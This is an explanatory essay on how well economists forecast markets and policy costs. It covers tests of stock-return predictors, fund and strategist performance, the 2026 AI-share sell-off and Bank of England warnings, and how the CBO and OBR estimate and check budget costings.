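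Julian Simon, in *The Art of Forecasting: A Wager* (1994), took up McCloskey's challenge. He agreed that nobody can predict short-run movements in interest rates, exchange rates or share prices, but thought long-run trends were easy to predict. He offered to bet her at odds of 51 to 49 that raw materials would be cheaper in five years, and said he would make such bets in a futures market if one existed for periods that long. Since none did, his failure to make a fortune from these forecasts doesn't show that they were wrong. But his willingness to bet shows only that he believed them. His main evidence was that resource prices had always fallen, and a structural break could end that trend.

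In *Quotation of the Day* (2021), the economist Donald Boudreaux puts McCloskey's question to academics who claim to have found large unexploited profits in other markets, including the labour market. He reports that David Henderson, also an economist, thinks this response is inappropriate. The question is reasonable when the claim implies that a newcomer could easily make money. If firms in a city pay workers far less than their work is worth, a rival should be able to hire them for slightly more and still profit. But it may be hard to set up a rival firm, or for workers to change jobs. Some claims also imply no profit for anyone. An economist who correctly estimates the harm done by a factory's smoke cannot trade on the estimate, because nobody owns the air.

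An economist's lack of wealth is also no evidence against predictions of patterns, such as Hayek's about rent ceilings. Michael Bordo, commenting on McCloskey's 1992 article, thought that such predictions could help policymakers.

The question doesn't apply to calculations such as the cost of a pension. If a government raises its state pension by £10 a week and 12 million people draw it, the increase costs 10 × 52 × 12 million, or about £6.2 billion a year. The official who works this out can't make money from it, and trading won't change the number of pensioners, so her salary is no evidence of whether her estimate is right.

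Whether a pension paid out of invested savings has enough money behind it depends on predictions of asset prices, according to a VoxEU column on the 2013 prize. To pay £100 in twenty years, a fund needs about £38 today if its investments earn 5 percent a year, and about £55 if they earn 3 percent. An actuary may know fairly precisely how many pensioners the fund will have to pay, but has no special knowledge of what return it will earn.

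## What happens when market predictions are tested?

If prices already reflect what traders know, a rule for forecasting them should fail when tested on new data. Economists have run this test most often on the equity premium, the return on shares minus the return on short-term government debt. Since the 1980s they have proposed dozens of variables to predict it, including interest rates, consumer spending and the ratio of dividends to share prices.

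### Forecasting the return on shares

Researchers typically chose an equation by fitting it to several decades of returns, then reported that its variable had predicted those same returns well. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Goyal and Welch instead tested each variable out of sample, on returns that had not been used to fit the equation, and compared its forecasts with the average of past returns.

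The usual score for this comparison is the out-of-sample R²:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictor ÷ mean squared error of the historical average)

If the historical average has a mean squared error of 20 and the predictor has one of 19.9, the R² is 0.5 percent. A negative R² means the investor would have done better to ignore the predictor. Goyal and Welch found that none of the variables would have helped a real investor beat the historical average, and most would have led to worse results.

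Researchers kept proposing new variables. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 of them, along with the original 17, on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a statistically significant relationship with returns even in-sample (on the data used to fit the equation). Half of the others forecast badly out-of-sample, so fewer than ten of the 29 passed both tests.

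The table gives some results from the working-paper version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, whose data end in 2020. The t-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. Economists usually take values above 2 or below -2 as evidence of a real effect.

| Predictor | In-sample t-statistic | Out-of-sample R², percent |
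|---|---|---|
| Companies' investment relative to their capital | −3.4 | 2.3 |
| Accruals (reported profits not yet received in cash) | 3.0 | 16.7 |
| Growth in consumer spending at the end of the year | −1.8 | 6.9 |
| Index of investor sentiment | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| Consumer spending relative to its recent trend | −3.6 | −1.2 |
| Dividends relative to share prices | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Consumer spending relative to wealth | 0.5 | −11.6 |

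The first three are among the few that hold up out of sample. Investor sentiment and spending relative to trend fit past data well but forecast worse than the historical average. Of the 54 results in the full list, 38 have a negative out-of-sample R².

Even the variables that survived should be treated with some caution. The test period includes the years in which the original researchers found them, which makes them look better. The accruals result depends on only a few dozen annual returns. Nine of the 54 results pass a conventional test of significance, but luck alone would be expected to produce two or three. Several of the nine are the same variable tested twice.

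### What a tiny edge is worth

In a 2008 reply to Goyal and Welch, John Campbell and Samuel Thompson showed that many of the predictors beat the historical average if the investor applies some common sense, such as ignoring any forecast that shares will return less than safe debt. The R² was still tiny, but they argued that a tiny R² can be worth a lot of money.

Suppose shares earn an average excess return of 6 percent a year with a standard deviation of 16 percent, which is 0.5 percent a month with a standard deviation of 4.6 percent. A predictor with a monthly R² of 0.5 percent gives forecasts that vary around 0.5 percent with a standard deviation of √0.005 × 4.6, or about 0.33. A forecast one standard deviation above average is therefore 0.83 percent, and one standard deviation below is 0.17 percent.

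An investor who would otherwise keep 78 percent of her savings in shares might cut that to about 27 percent in the bad month and borrow to hold about 130 percent in the good one. Her average excess return rises from 4.7 to 6.7 percent a year, but part of the increase compensates her for extra risk, since the standard deviation of her returns also rises, from 12.5 to 15 percent. If her risk stayed the same, the predictor would add about 0.9 percentage points a year before trading costs, which is a substantial gain for a pension fund.

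But she has to know in advance that the predictor works, and returns vary so much that she would need decades to find out. The standard error of an average over N years is 16 ÷ √N, so the t-statistic for the equity premium itself is 6 ÷ (16 ÷ √N). It reaches 2 when N is (2 × 16 ÷ 6)², or about 28 years. Even then, bad luck would leave the measured t-statistic below 2 in about half of all 28-year periods.

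The predictor takes longer to verify. Its contribution is like a separate bet whose average yearly profit is about a quarter of its standard deviation, so its t-statistic takes about (2 ÷ 0.25)², or 64, years to reach 2. A structural break may well change the relationship between the predictor and returns before then. Campbell and Thompson are right that small predictability can be valuable, but as Goyal and Welch point out, an investor could rarely have identified it in time.

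### Returns over ten years

The best-known case for predictability concerns longer periods. Campbell and Robert Shiller divided share prices by companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, and found that a high ratio tended to precede poor returns over the next decade. This is reasonable, because an investor who pays more for the same earnings should expect a lower return.

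In early 1997 the ratio for American shares was about 28, far above its long-run average. Campbell and Shiller's equations implied that over the next ten years investors would earn close to nothing after inflation and prices would fall substantially. Prices instead rose by about 45 percent more than inflation. At the market's peak in 2000 the ratio was about 44, and this time the prediction of poor returns was correct. Investors lost around 3 percent a year after inflation over the next decade. At the start of 2014 the ratio was about 25, again well above average, but investors earned about 9 percent a year after inflation over the next ten years.

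The relationship between the ratio and later returns looks strong in charts because they can include a ten-year return starting from every month since 1871. But each of those periods overlaps almost entirely with the next, and the data contain only about 15 separate decades. The ratio probably helps predict long-run returns, but its predictions for any one decade are too unreliable for a government to plan on.

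### Machine learning

Machine-learning methods can search for patterns that no economist has thought of. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu (2020) tested several on 60 years of data for nearly 30,000 American shares. Their best neural network had an out-of-sample R² of about 0.4 percent for monthly returns on individual shares, measured against a forecast of zero. That is small, but a fund that spreads its bets over thousands of shares can profit from a much weaker signal than someone forecasting the whole market.

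Investors would lose part of this profit to trading costs. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker (2023) found that machine-learning strategies earned much of their return from tiny, distressed or volatile shares, which are expensive to trade. Other patterns fade once people know about them. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published predictors of which shares would do best. The predictors' returns were 26 percent lower after the original researchers' data ended, and 58 percent lower after publication. The first drop is a rough upper limit on how much of the original returns came from luck. Much of the further drop probably came from investors reading the research and trading on it.

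The sharpest recent dispute is about predicting the market as a whole. Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou (2024) argued that economists had used models that were too simple. They turned 15 standard predictors, most of them from Goyal and Welch's list, into thousands of random variations. They then estimated a model with far more parameters than data points, sometimes on only 12 months of returns. The model timed the American market profitably in out-of-sample tests, although statisticians would normally expect such a model to fit noise.

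Stefan Nagel (2025) offered a simpler explanation. He showed that with so many parameters and so few months of data, the forecast is just a weighted average of the last 12 returns, with the largest weights on the most recent. So the model buys after the market has risen, and bets less when the predictors are volatile. That strategy happened to work in the historical American data. When Nagel tested the method on artificial data in which rises tended to be followed by falls, it produced the same strategy and lost money. Kelly and Malamud have defended their approach.

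*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) compares the large model with tougher benchmarks, including a linear model with the same 15 predictors and the average return over the training window. It also measures how closely the model's portfolio tracks one based on that average, which bears directly on Nagel's objection. More tests on the same American returns can settle what the model is doing, but not whether it will keep making money, because both sides already know how those returns turned out.

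### Exchange rates

Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff (1983) tested exchange-rate models against the no-change forecast. The models were based on the leading theories of the time, which explained exchange rates by money supplies, national incomes, interest rates and trade balances. They forecast the dollar against the pound, the mark and the yen up to a year ahead. Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual later values of money, income and interest rates, which a real forecaster would not have had, but the models still did no better than the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast was also inaccurate, with a typical error of about 13 percent for the mark a year ahead.

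This result is worse for economists than failing to forecast news, because a model that can't explain a currency's value even when given next year's interest rates is missing something about what moves the currency.

Thirty years later Barbara Rossi (2013) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that whether exchange rates are predictable is a question with the answer "It depends". Some models beat the no-change forecast for some currencies, periods and horizons, but none did so reliably. Charles Engel and Steve Wu (2024) found that a standard model, with interest rates, expected inflation, the trade balance and measures of investors' fear, has fitted the dollar well this century. They suggest that it fitted badly in the 1970s because monetary policy was erratic. But the model explains each month's exchange rate partly by investors' fear in the same month, so anyone using it to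 forecast the dollar would first have to forecast that fear.

### Professional investors

Fund managers have research budgets and good reasons to find whatever is predictable in markets, but most American funds that pick large-company shares have recently done worse than the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), a scorecard from the index provider S&P Dow Jones Indices, reports that 67 percent of these funds did worse than the index in the first half of 2026. The figure was 79 percent in 2025 and, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026), 65 percent in 2024.

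Conditions in early 2026 should have suited these managers. Smaller companies did much better than the very large ones that dominate the index, so a large-company fund could have gained by holding a few of them. Managers did better in other markets. Only 38 percent of emerging-market funds and 42 percent of general investment-grade bond funds lagged their index.

S&P earns fees when funds track its indices, so it has a financial interest in these numbers. However, InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* also reports poor results for active funds. Three-quarters trailed comparable index funds over the ten years to June 2026. Bond managers did best, with 45 percent surviving and beating their passive rivals.

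Most active funds trail the market, but that alone doesn't prove their managers lack skill. All investors together own the whole market, so the average actively managed dollar earns the market return before costs and less after them. A better test of skill is whether successful funds keep succeeding. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* found that funds in the top half stayed there over five years less often than they would have by chance.

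Jonathan Berk and Richard Green (2004) explained how this could happen even if some managers are skilled. Investors put more money into a successful fund until the manager runs out of good ideas for investing it, and the fund's return falls until it is no better than an index fund's. On this view, skilled managers collect the gains from their skill in fees. An outsider would find it hard to tell skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns. A manager who truly beats the market by an average of 1 percentage point a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points, needs (2 × 5 ÷ 1)², or 100, years of results to reach a t-statistic of 2.

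### Year-end targets

Every December, strategists at banks and brokers forecast where the S&P 500 will be a year later. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), the average forecast missed by at least 10 percentage points every year from 2017 to 2024. The strategists did better in 2025, when they expected the index to end the year at 6,614 and it finished about 3 percentage points higher.

Strategists have done roughly as well as someone who forecasts the same return every year. A constant forecast of an 8 percent rise would have missed by more than 10 points in seven of those eight years, and by about 8 in 2025. The median strategist missed by an average of 12.9 points between 2000 and 2020, according to the research firm Bespoke Investment Group. If yearly returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16 points, someone who always forecasts the true average will miss by about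 12.8 points on average.

Updating the forecasts during the year doesn't seem to help much. In April 2025, after President Trump's tariffs had sent the S&P 500 down to 5,364, strategists had cut their average year-end target to 6,067, according to Fortune (2025). The highest target was 57 percent above the lowest, the widest gap for that time of year since at least 2000. Prices then recovered, and in September *Wall Street strategists chase S&P 500 like few times in history* (Semenova, 2025) reported that the index was nearly 3 percent above the raised average target. The original December forecast turned out to be more accurate than either revision.

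The average strategist expected the index to gain 11 percent in 2026, from about 6,845 to near 7,600. On 6 October it reached a record of 7,818, up 14 percent for the year, and the forecast looked too low. By 20 November it had dropped to about 6,910, up 1 percent, and the forecast looked far too high. The targets and implied returns in *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) put the close on 4 December at about 7,300, a gain of nearly 7 percent. A forecast tells an investor very little if it can look too low and then far too high within seven weeks.

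The strategists' targets also understate the risk, as growth forecasts do before a recession. In Bloomberg's main survey for 2026, they ranged from 7,000 to 8,100, a gap of 16 percent, the narrowest since at least 2018. If yearly returns followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, a range covering two-thirds of possible years would be twice as wide. In Reuters' *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026), the average target for the end of 2027 is 8,591, about 17 percent above the index at the time. None of the strategists in Reuters' or Ro's lists expects a fall, although the index has fallen in about one year in four.

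### The AI sell-off of 2026

Some people did foresee trouble in 2026, in that they identified the market's weak point as shares in companies that build or use artificial intelligence, which had driven much of its rise. The S&P 500 closed on 20 November more than 10 percent below its October record. It had its biggest weekly gain since April 2025 the following week, according to Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026), and then AI shares fell again. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described investors' main worry as whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres. A press report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was missing its internal revenue targets triggered the latest fall.

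The Bank of England had described this danger a year earlier. In the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the Bank's committee responsible for spotting threats to the financial system called share prices "stretched", particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. It said they were exposed if expectations about AI became less optimistic. The five largest companies made up nearly 30 percent of the S&P 500, more than at any time in 50 years, and share prices were almost as high relative to the past decade's earnings as at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000. Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* (2025) noted that the US Federal Reserve was not giving the same warning.

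But the Committee had been warning of a sharp fall since at least March 2024, when the Bank of England (2024) said that the risk had increased and City AM's *Bank of England flags danger of ‘sharp correction’ in asset prices* reported record highs in many markets. It repeated the warning in the Bank of England's June 2024 *Financial Stability Report* (2024), in October (Milliken and Abdulla, Reuters), in its November report, in July 2025 (Robinson, *Probability Of Sharp Fall In Risky Asset Prices High*) and in December (The Standard, *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*). The table compares the S&P 500 when the Bank published each warning with its level on 20 November 2026.

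| Warning published | S&P 500 that day | Change by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 5,248 | +32% |
| June 2024 | 5,483 | +26% |
| October 2024 | 5,710 | +21% |
| November 2024 | 6,032 | +15% |
| July 2025 | 6,263 | +10% |
| October 2025 | 6,754 | +2% |
| December 2025 | 6,829 | +1% |

An investor who sold immediately after any of the seven warnings and bought back during the sell-off would have paid more than she sold for. After the last two, she would have lost little, since she could have earned interest in the meantime. Later warnings were better timed. In July 2026 the Bank's governor said that the risk of a sharp correction "remains high" (Bailey, 2026, *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*), when the index was roughly 8 percent above its November level. He warned of AI market shocks again on 1 October (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*), five days before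 the record high.

An investor who sold at the time of any of the Bank's 2024 warnings could have bought back at a lower price in early April 2025, when the tariffs briefly took the index to 4,983. This is weaker evidence for the Bank's warnings than it seems, because the Bank gave no date and falls of 10 percent or more have happened about every two years on average since the Second World War. A warning that a sharp fall may come, repeated every few months, is almost certain to be followed by one eventually.

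The Bank has a better claim to have understood the mechanism. The 2024 warnings mostly blamed interest rates, weak growth and geopolitics, and the Committee singled out AI earnings only from October 2025. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed the recent volatility partly to repeated swings in expectations of those earnings, and said that weaknesses the Bank had already identified had amplified some market moves. Higher energy prices and interest rates also contributed. The damage to other markets has been limited so far.

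Peter Berezin of BCA Research, a Canadian firm, made the bolder prediction that an "AI reality check" would send the S&P 500 down to 5,280 by the end of 2026 and then push the United States into recession. Investors did begin to doubt AI profits, but on 4 December the index was still 38 percent above his target and no recession had started. Berezin had also been the most pessimistic strategist in 2025, when he expected a recession that did not happen.

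The Bank's warnings, like those before 2008, could be useful to a bank supervisor even without a date. But the Committee doesn't seem to have treated them as a forecast of an imminent crash. It kept the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra requirement that it can relax in a crisis, at its neutral rate of 2 percent in both October 2025 and July 2026. In December 2025, while warning that risks had risen, the Bank announced the first cut in British banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis.

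## How do economists estimate what a policy will cost?

Governments also need to know how a new law will affect the public budget. Economists estimate this by projecting the budget with and without the law and taking the difference. A real estimate takes more steps than the earlier pension example, in which £10 a week for 12 million pensioners costs about £6.2 billion a year.

### Building the estimate

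Analysts start with the baseline, because a policy costs only what it adds to existing plans. Britain's state pension rises every year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 percent. If pensioners were already due £6 of a £10 weekly increase, the new policy adds only £4 a week and costs about £2.5 billion a year. The OBR's *Policy costings and our forecast* (2014) lists the assumed path of dozens of taxes and benefits. Fuel duty rises with prices in the baseline, so the Treasury recorded a cost when the government cancelled an increase due in September 2014.

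Analysts then count the people or transactions affected. For income tax, British officials take a detailed sample of taxpayers' records, usually a few years old, and project it forward using the OBR's forecasts of jobs and earnings, so even this step depends on a forecast. Sometimes they build the count in stages. In 2019 Congress extended disability payments to more veterans who had served in the seas near Vietnam. CBO (2025) explains that it knew how many had served there, then estimated how many were still alive, how many had an illness linked to the herbicide Agent Orange, and how many already received a payment. For a 2023 bill on chemical spills, CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average cost of $230,000, or roughly $18 million a year.

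Economists then apply the old and new rules to the same population. The OBR calls the difference between the two results the static effect. It includes automatic effects on other benefits. For example, Pension Credit tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners, so it shrinks when their state pension rises. If 1 million of the 12 million pensioners lost a pound of Pension Credit for each extra pound of pension, the £4 increase would cost £2.3 billion instead of £2.5 billion.

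When a budget contains several measures, the estimated cost of each can depend on the order in which analysts cost them. Suppose a government raises a tax from 20 to 22 percent on a base of £100 billion, and also extends it to another £10 billion of sales. If analysts cost the rate rise first, it raises £2 billion and the extension raises £2.2 billion. If they cost the extension first, it raises £2 billion and the rate rise raises £2.2 billion. The total is £4.2 billion either way. The Treasury follows the order of its scorecard, the list of costings it publishes with each Budget.

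### How people respond

A higher tax usually shrinks what it taxes, because people buy less of it, work less or find ways to avoid paying. The table shows how much this matters for the rise from 20 to 22 percent, excluding the extension. The tax raised £20 billion before the change.

| Fall in the base | New base, £ billion | Revenue at 22 percent, £ billion | Extra revenue, £ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
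| None | 100 | 22.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 percent | 98 | 21.56 | 1.56 |
| 5 percent | 95 | 20.90 | 0.90 |
| 9.1 percent | 90.9 | 20.00 | 0 |

The government gains 2 pence on each pound that stays in the tax base but loses the 20 pence it used to collect on each pound that leaves.

Analysts usually measure the behavioural response with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. In 2014 the OBR assumed that a 1 percent cut in fuel prices raised fuel consumption by 0.07 percent at first and 0.13 percent in the long run, as drivers had time to adjust. Smokers respond far more strongly. According to OBR (2023), a tobacco duty increase loses about 80 percent of the revenue it would raise if behaviour did not change, partly because smokers switch to hand-rolled or illegal tobacco.

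High earners also respond strongly. In 2012 the British government cut the top rate of income tax, on incomes above £150,000, from 50 to 45 percent. If taxpayers had not changed their behaviour, the cut would have cost £3.8 billion a year by 2015–16, but the OBR's central estimate after allowing for behaviour was only £100 million. Officials assumed that these taxpayers' taxable income rises by 0.45 percent for every 1 percent rise in the share they keep of each extra pound. Someone on £250,000 saves £5,000 from the cut before any change in behaviour. She now keeps 55 pence of each extra pound instead of 50, a rise of 10 percent, so her taxable income should rise by 4.5 percent, or £11,250. The 45 percent tax on that is about £5,060, so the cut costs the government nothing. For someone on £500,000, the same arithmetic gives a net cost of about £7,400. The result depends heavily on the 0.45,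 and the OBR notes that academic estimates of this response vary widely.

People also change the timing of what they do. Before the 50 percent rate began in 2010, company directors brought income forward to pay tax at the old rate, and some put off income when they knew the rate would fall to 45. Measures against tax avoidance tend to raise less over time as people find new loopholes. British officials assume that a narrow measure aimed at aggressive avoiders will lose 80 to 100 percent of its yield by the end of the five-year forecast, and that a very broad one will lose 5 to 10 percent. Estimates therefore give a separate figure for each year, over five years on the Treasury's scorecard and ten in CBO's estimates.

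A policy's cost sometimes depends on decisions by a few governments rather than by millions of people. In 2012 the Supreme Court made an expansion of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, optional for the states. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated what share of the people affected would live in states that expanded the programme fully, partly or not at all, rather than trying to predict each state's choice. It aimed for the middle of the likely outcomes.

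### Effects on the whole economy

A conventional estimate includes changes in behaviour caused by the policy but assumes that the size of the economy stays the same. A dynamic estimate adds the policy's effects on total output, employment, inflation and interest rates, and the resulting changes in tax revenue and government spending. These terms can be confusing because the OBR sometimes uses "dynamic" for any change in behaviour, and people often call conventional estimates "static".

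The OBR includes these wider effects in its economic forecast rather than in the cost of each measure. To estimate effects on demand, it uses fiscal multipliers, which show how much output changes for each £1 change in taxes or public spending. The table applies the OBR's published multipliers to an extra £10 billion a year of spending on capital projects, such as roads and hospitals, and separately to a tax rise of £10 billion a year.

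| | First year | 1 year later | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending multiplier | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Rise in demand, £ billion | 10.0 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Tax multiplier | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fall in demand, £ billion | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

A tax rise has a smaller effect at first because people pay part of it out of savings or by buying fewer imports. Five years after the government starts spending the extra £10 billion a year, demand is no higher than it would have been without it. The OBR assumes that by then interest rates, wages and the exchange rate have risen enough to displace the same amount of other spending.

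The extra output pays for part of the policy. Suppose the government gets back 40 pence in higher taxes and lower benefits for each extra pound of output. It would recover £4 billion of the £10 billion it spends in the first year and nothing in the sixth. Over the six years, it would recover about £10 billion of the £60 billion spent.

The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, objects that under these assumptions even a permanent change in public spending has no effect on GDP after five years. This is true of the effect through demand, but the OBR separately estimates effects on the economy's capacity, which can last. In 2020 it estimated that the government's plan to raise public investment by more than 30 percent could eventually make the economy about 2.5 percent larger, with most of the gain coming well after its five-year forecast ended.

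In a reply to a freedom of information request, OBR (2024) says that choosing multipliers is "ultimately a judgment" by its senior committee, which weighs studies that use different methods, countries and periods. The committee halved the welfare multiplier, from 0.60 to 0.30, for compensation to victims of infected blood and of the Post Office scandal, because people tend to spend less of a large windfall. According to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the committee also reduced the estimated boost from the October 2024 Budget by 0.2 percent of GDP, because the economy was already close to its capacity.

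Dynamic estimates can differ even on whether a policy's wider effects save money or cost it. In 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large package of tax cuts and spending changes. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (February 2026), CBO estimated that by 2034 the act would lower revenue by $4.5 trillion and cut spending by $1.1 trillion, a conventional cost of $3.4 trillion. CBO (2026), a working paper on its methods, notes that conventional estimates also leave out interest on the extra debt. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* adds about $0.7 trillion of interest, for a total of $4.1 trillion. In CBO's dynamic estimate, faster growth saves $280 billion but higher interest rates cost $405 billion, raising the total to $4.2 trillion.

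The committee's comparison of the wider effects in six estimates shows how little agreement there is.

| Forecaster | Change in the act's cost from its effects on the economy |
|---|---|
| Budget Lab at Yale | +$1.6 trillion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (excluding interest) | +$420 billion |
| CBO | +$125 billion |
| Tax Policy Center | +$100 billion |
| Tax Foundation | −$1 trillion |
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | −$2.1 trillion |

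The Tax Foundation estimates a large saving partly because it leaves out the effect of extra government debt on interest rates and growth. The White House was estimating the effects of its own policy, and the committee calls the White House figure far outside the mainstream.

A House rule requires CBO to make a dynamic estimate for major bills where practicable. *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*, a Congressional Research Service report, sets out the arguments for and against such rules. Supporters say that ignoring effects on growth biases Congress against policies that promote it. Opponents say these effects are too uncertain to rely on, and that assuming the same GDP for every bill is at least consistent. The OBR adds that interest groups like dynamic estimates when they make a tax cut look cheaper, but may be less keen on them when a tax change damages the economy.

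In 2013 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used a model of the whole economy to study the cut in corporation tax from 28 to 20 percent. It estimated that growth would eventually recover 45 to 60 percent of the static cost. The OBR expected a similar rise in investment but smaller rises in wages and consumption, partly because HMRC's model left out how the Bank of England would respond.

The spread of estimates for the American act supports opponents of counting a policy's effects on the economy when Congress needs one number to enforce budget rules. But assuming no effect is also a guess, and for some policies a poor one. It makes sense to publish separate estimates with and without these effects.

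### Who prepares estimates and who checks them

In the United States, a 1974 law requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves. For tax bills, CBO uses estimates by the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, which has members from both chambers. CBO describes its estimates as advisory, and the Budget Committees decide whether to enforce any limit on spending or borrowing.

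In Britain the government estimates the cost of its own policies, and the OBR checks the results. The Treasury usually sends the OBR a first list of possible measures seven to nine weeks before a Budget. The department responsible for each measure, most often HMRC or the Department for Work and Pensions, writes a note that sets out the data, the assumptions and the expected cost in each year. OBR staff question the note and suggest changes, sometimes over several drafts.

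At the end of the process, the OBR either certifies the costing as "reasonable and central", disagrees with it, or says it had too little time or information to judge. Certification means that the OBR accepts the figure as a fair middle estimate, not that the figure is reliable or the policy is a good use of money. If the OBR disagreed, it would put its own figure in its forecast and say so, but by March 2014 it had never had to. That is only weak evidence that the government's first drafts were sound, because the two sides settle most arguments before publication. OBR (2018) reports that it could not certify three costings in that October's Budget because time ran out.

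The OBR depends on the departments it is checking because they hold the tax and benefit records. Where these are confidential, OBR staff see only totals. They can still test the assumptions behind an estimate, and the OBR's independence makes it harder for ministers to publish an implausibly low cost for a policy.

The OBR has also published uncertainty ratings for every costing since December 2014. OBR staff rate the data, the likely behaviour and the modelling separately, note which is the biggest concern, and give the costing an overall rating. They highlight costings rated "high" or "very high". The OBR calls the ratings subjective, but they are useful because the size of a measure is a poor guide to how uncertain it is. Changing the amount people can earn before paying income tax affects a lot of revenue, but officials have good records and models for it. In 2012 the OBR was much less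 sure about an agreement to tax British money held in Switzerland, because officials knew very little about how much there was or what its owners would do.

### Which errors cancel

Estimating a policy's cost differs from forecasting because economists estimate the difference between two futures, one with the policy and one without, and an error common to both largely cancels. Suppose economists expect a tax base of £100 billion, but an unforeseen recession reduces it to £90 billion, whether or not the tax rate rises from 20 to 22 percent. If taxpayers don't respond to the rise, a forecast of total revenue at the higher rate is £2.2 billion too high (£22 billion instead of £19.8 billion), but the estimate of the extra revenue from the rise is only £0.2 billion too high (£2 billion instead of £1.8 billion).

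| £ billion | Forecast | Outturn | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at 20 percent | 20.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| Revenue at 22 percent | 22.0 | 19.8 | 2.2 |
| Extra revenue from the rise | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The revenue forecast is at least £2 billion too high, but the estimate of what the tax rise brings in is only £0.2 billion too high. Although the two errors are the same as percentages, a minister who needs about £2 billion for a new programme still gets most of it, even though the economists failed to predict a recession.

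Errors in predicting how people will respond to a tax rise don't cancel out between the forecasts with and without the rise, because they affect only the forecast with it. Suppose a tax rate rises by 10 percent and the tax base shrinks by 5 percent instead of the expected 2. Total revenue is only 3 percent lower than expected, but the extra revenue from the rise is 42 percent lower. Past tax changes are an imperfect guide to the true response, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The Lucas critique applies here too, most of all to a new kind of tax.

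Errors in forecasting prices cancel out only when prices affect spending in the same way with and without the policy. The American government bases food aid for poor households on the cost of a standard basket of food, and reviews the basket every five years. A bill in 2024 would have limited increases in the basket's cost to general inflation. Suppose the programme costs $100 billion a year and CBO expects the next review to raise the cost by 5 percent more than inflation. CBO would then estimate that the limit saves $5 billion. But if the review would have added nothing, the limit would save nothing, so a 5 percent error in the baseline would make the whole estimate wrong. This is why CBO warns that a cost estimate is "the difference between two uncertain elements".

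The cost of a new benefit also depends on take-up, the share of eligible people who claim it. If 2 million people qualify for a benefit of £1,000 a year, it costs £1.2 billion if 60 percent of them claim and £1.6 billion if 80 percent do. Any error in the take-up estimate carries through to the costing, because the baseline doesn't include the benefit and so has no matching error to subtract. Officials can draw on experience with other benefits, which shows that people are more likely to claim larger sums, though the effect weakens once take-up passes about 70 percent. They also consider how easy it is to claim. They assumed higher take-up for Universal Credit than for the benefits it replaced, because people would make one simple claim instead of several.

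## How accurate are cost and budget estimates?

Economists can't check a cost estimate by waiting for the actual figure, as they can with an unemployment forecast. The estimate is the difference between the budget with a law and the budget without it, and only one of those budgets ever happens.

The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 shows why such estimates are hard to check. CBO expected it to cut 1999 spending on Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people over 65, by $16 billion. By July 1999, Medicare was on course to spend $22 billion less than CBO had projected with the law in place (Mochoruk and Sheiner, 2015, *CBO Scoring of Health Legislation*). Either the law saved more than twice as much as CBO had estimated, or spending would have been lower than CBO expected even without it. CBO attributed most of the gap to a separate campaign against fraud. It also concluded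 that one provision had saved more than Congress intended, because home-care agencies misread a limit on their average payment per patient as a limit for each patient.

Doug Elmendorf, then CBO's director, gave other reasons why cost estimates are hard to check in *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* (2013). Most are for bills that never become law, and Congress sometimes amends a bill after CBO has costed it. When a law changes an existing programme, its cost can't be separated from the rest of a much larger account. CBO can therefore mainly check its estimates for new programmes and for sums that departments track separately. These are not a random sample, so nobody can give an average error for cost estimates in general.

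### The cases CBO could check

Elmendorf compared these estimates with what the government later spent or, for the auctions, received.

| Law or programme | Estimate, $ billion | Outturn, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Transport spending under the 2009 stimulus, to 2012 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| All spending under the 2009 stimulus, to 2012 | 519 | 555 |
| Emergency unemployment benefits, 2008–12 | 199 | 208 |
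| Medicare's drug benefit, to 2013 | 552 | 358 |
| Radio spectrum auctions under a 1997 law | about 25 | about 17 |
| Radio spectrum auctions under a 2005 law | about 25 | about 33 |

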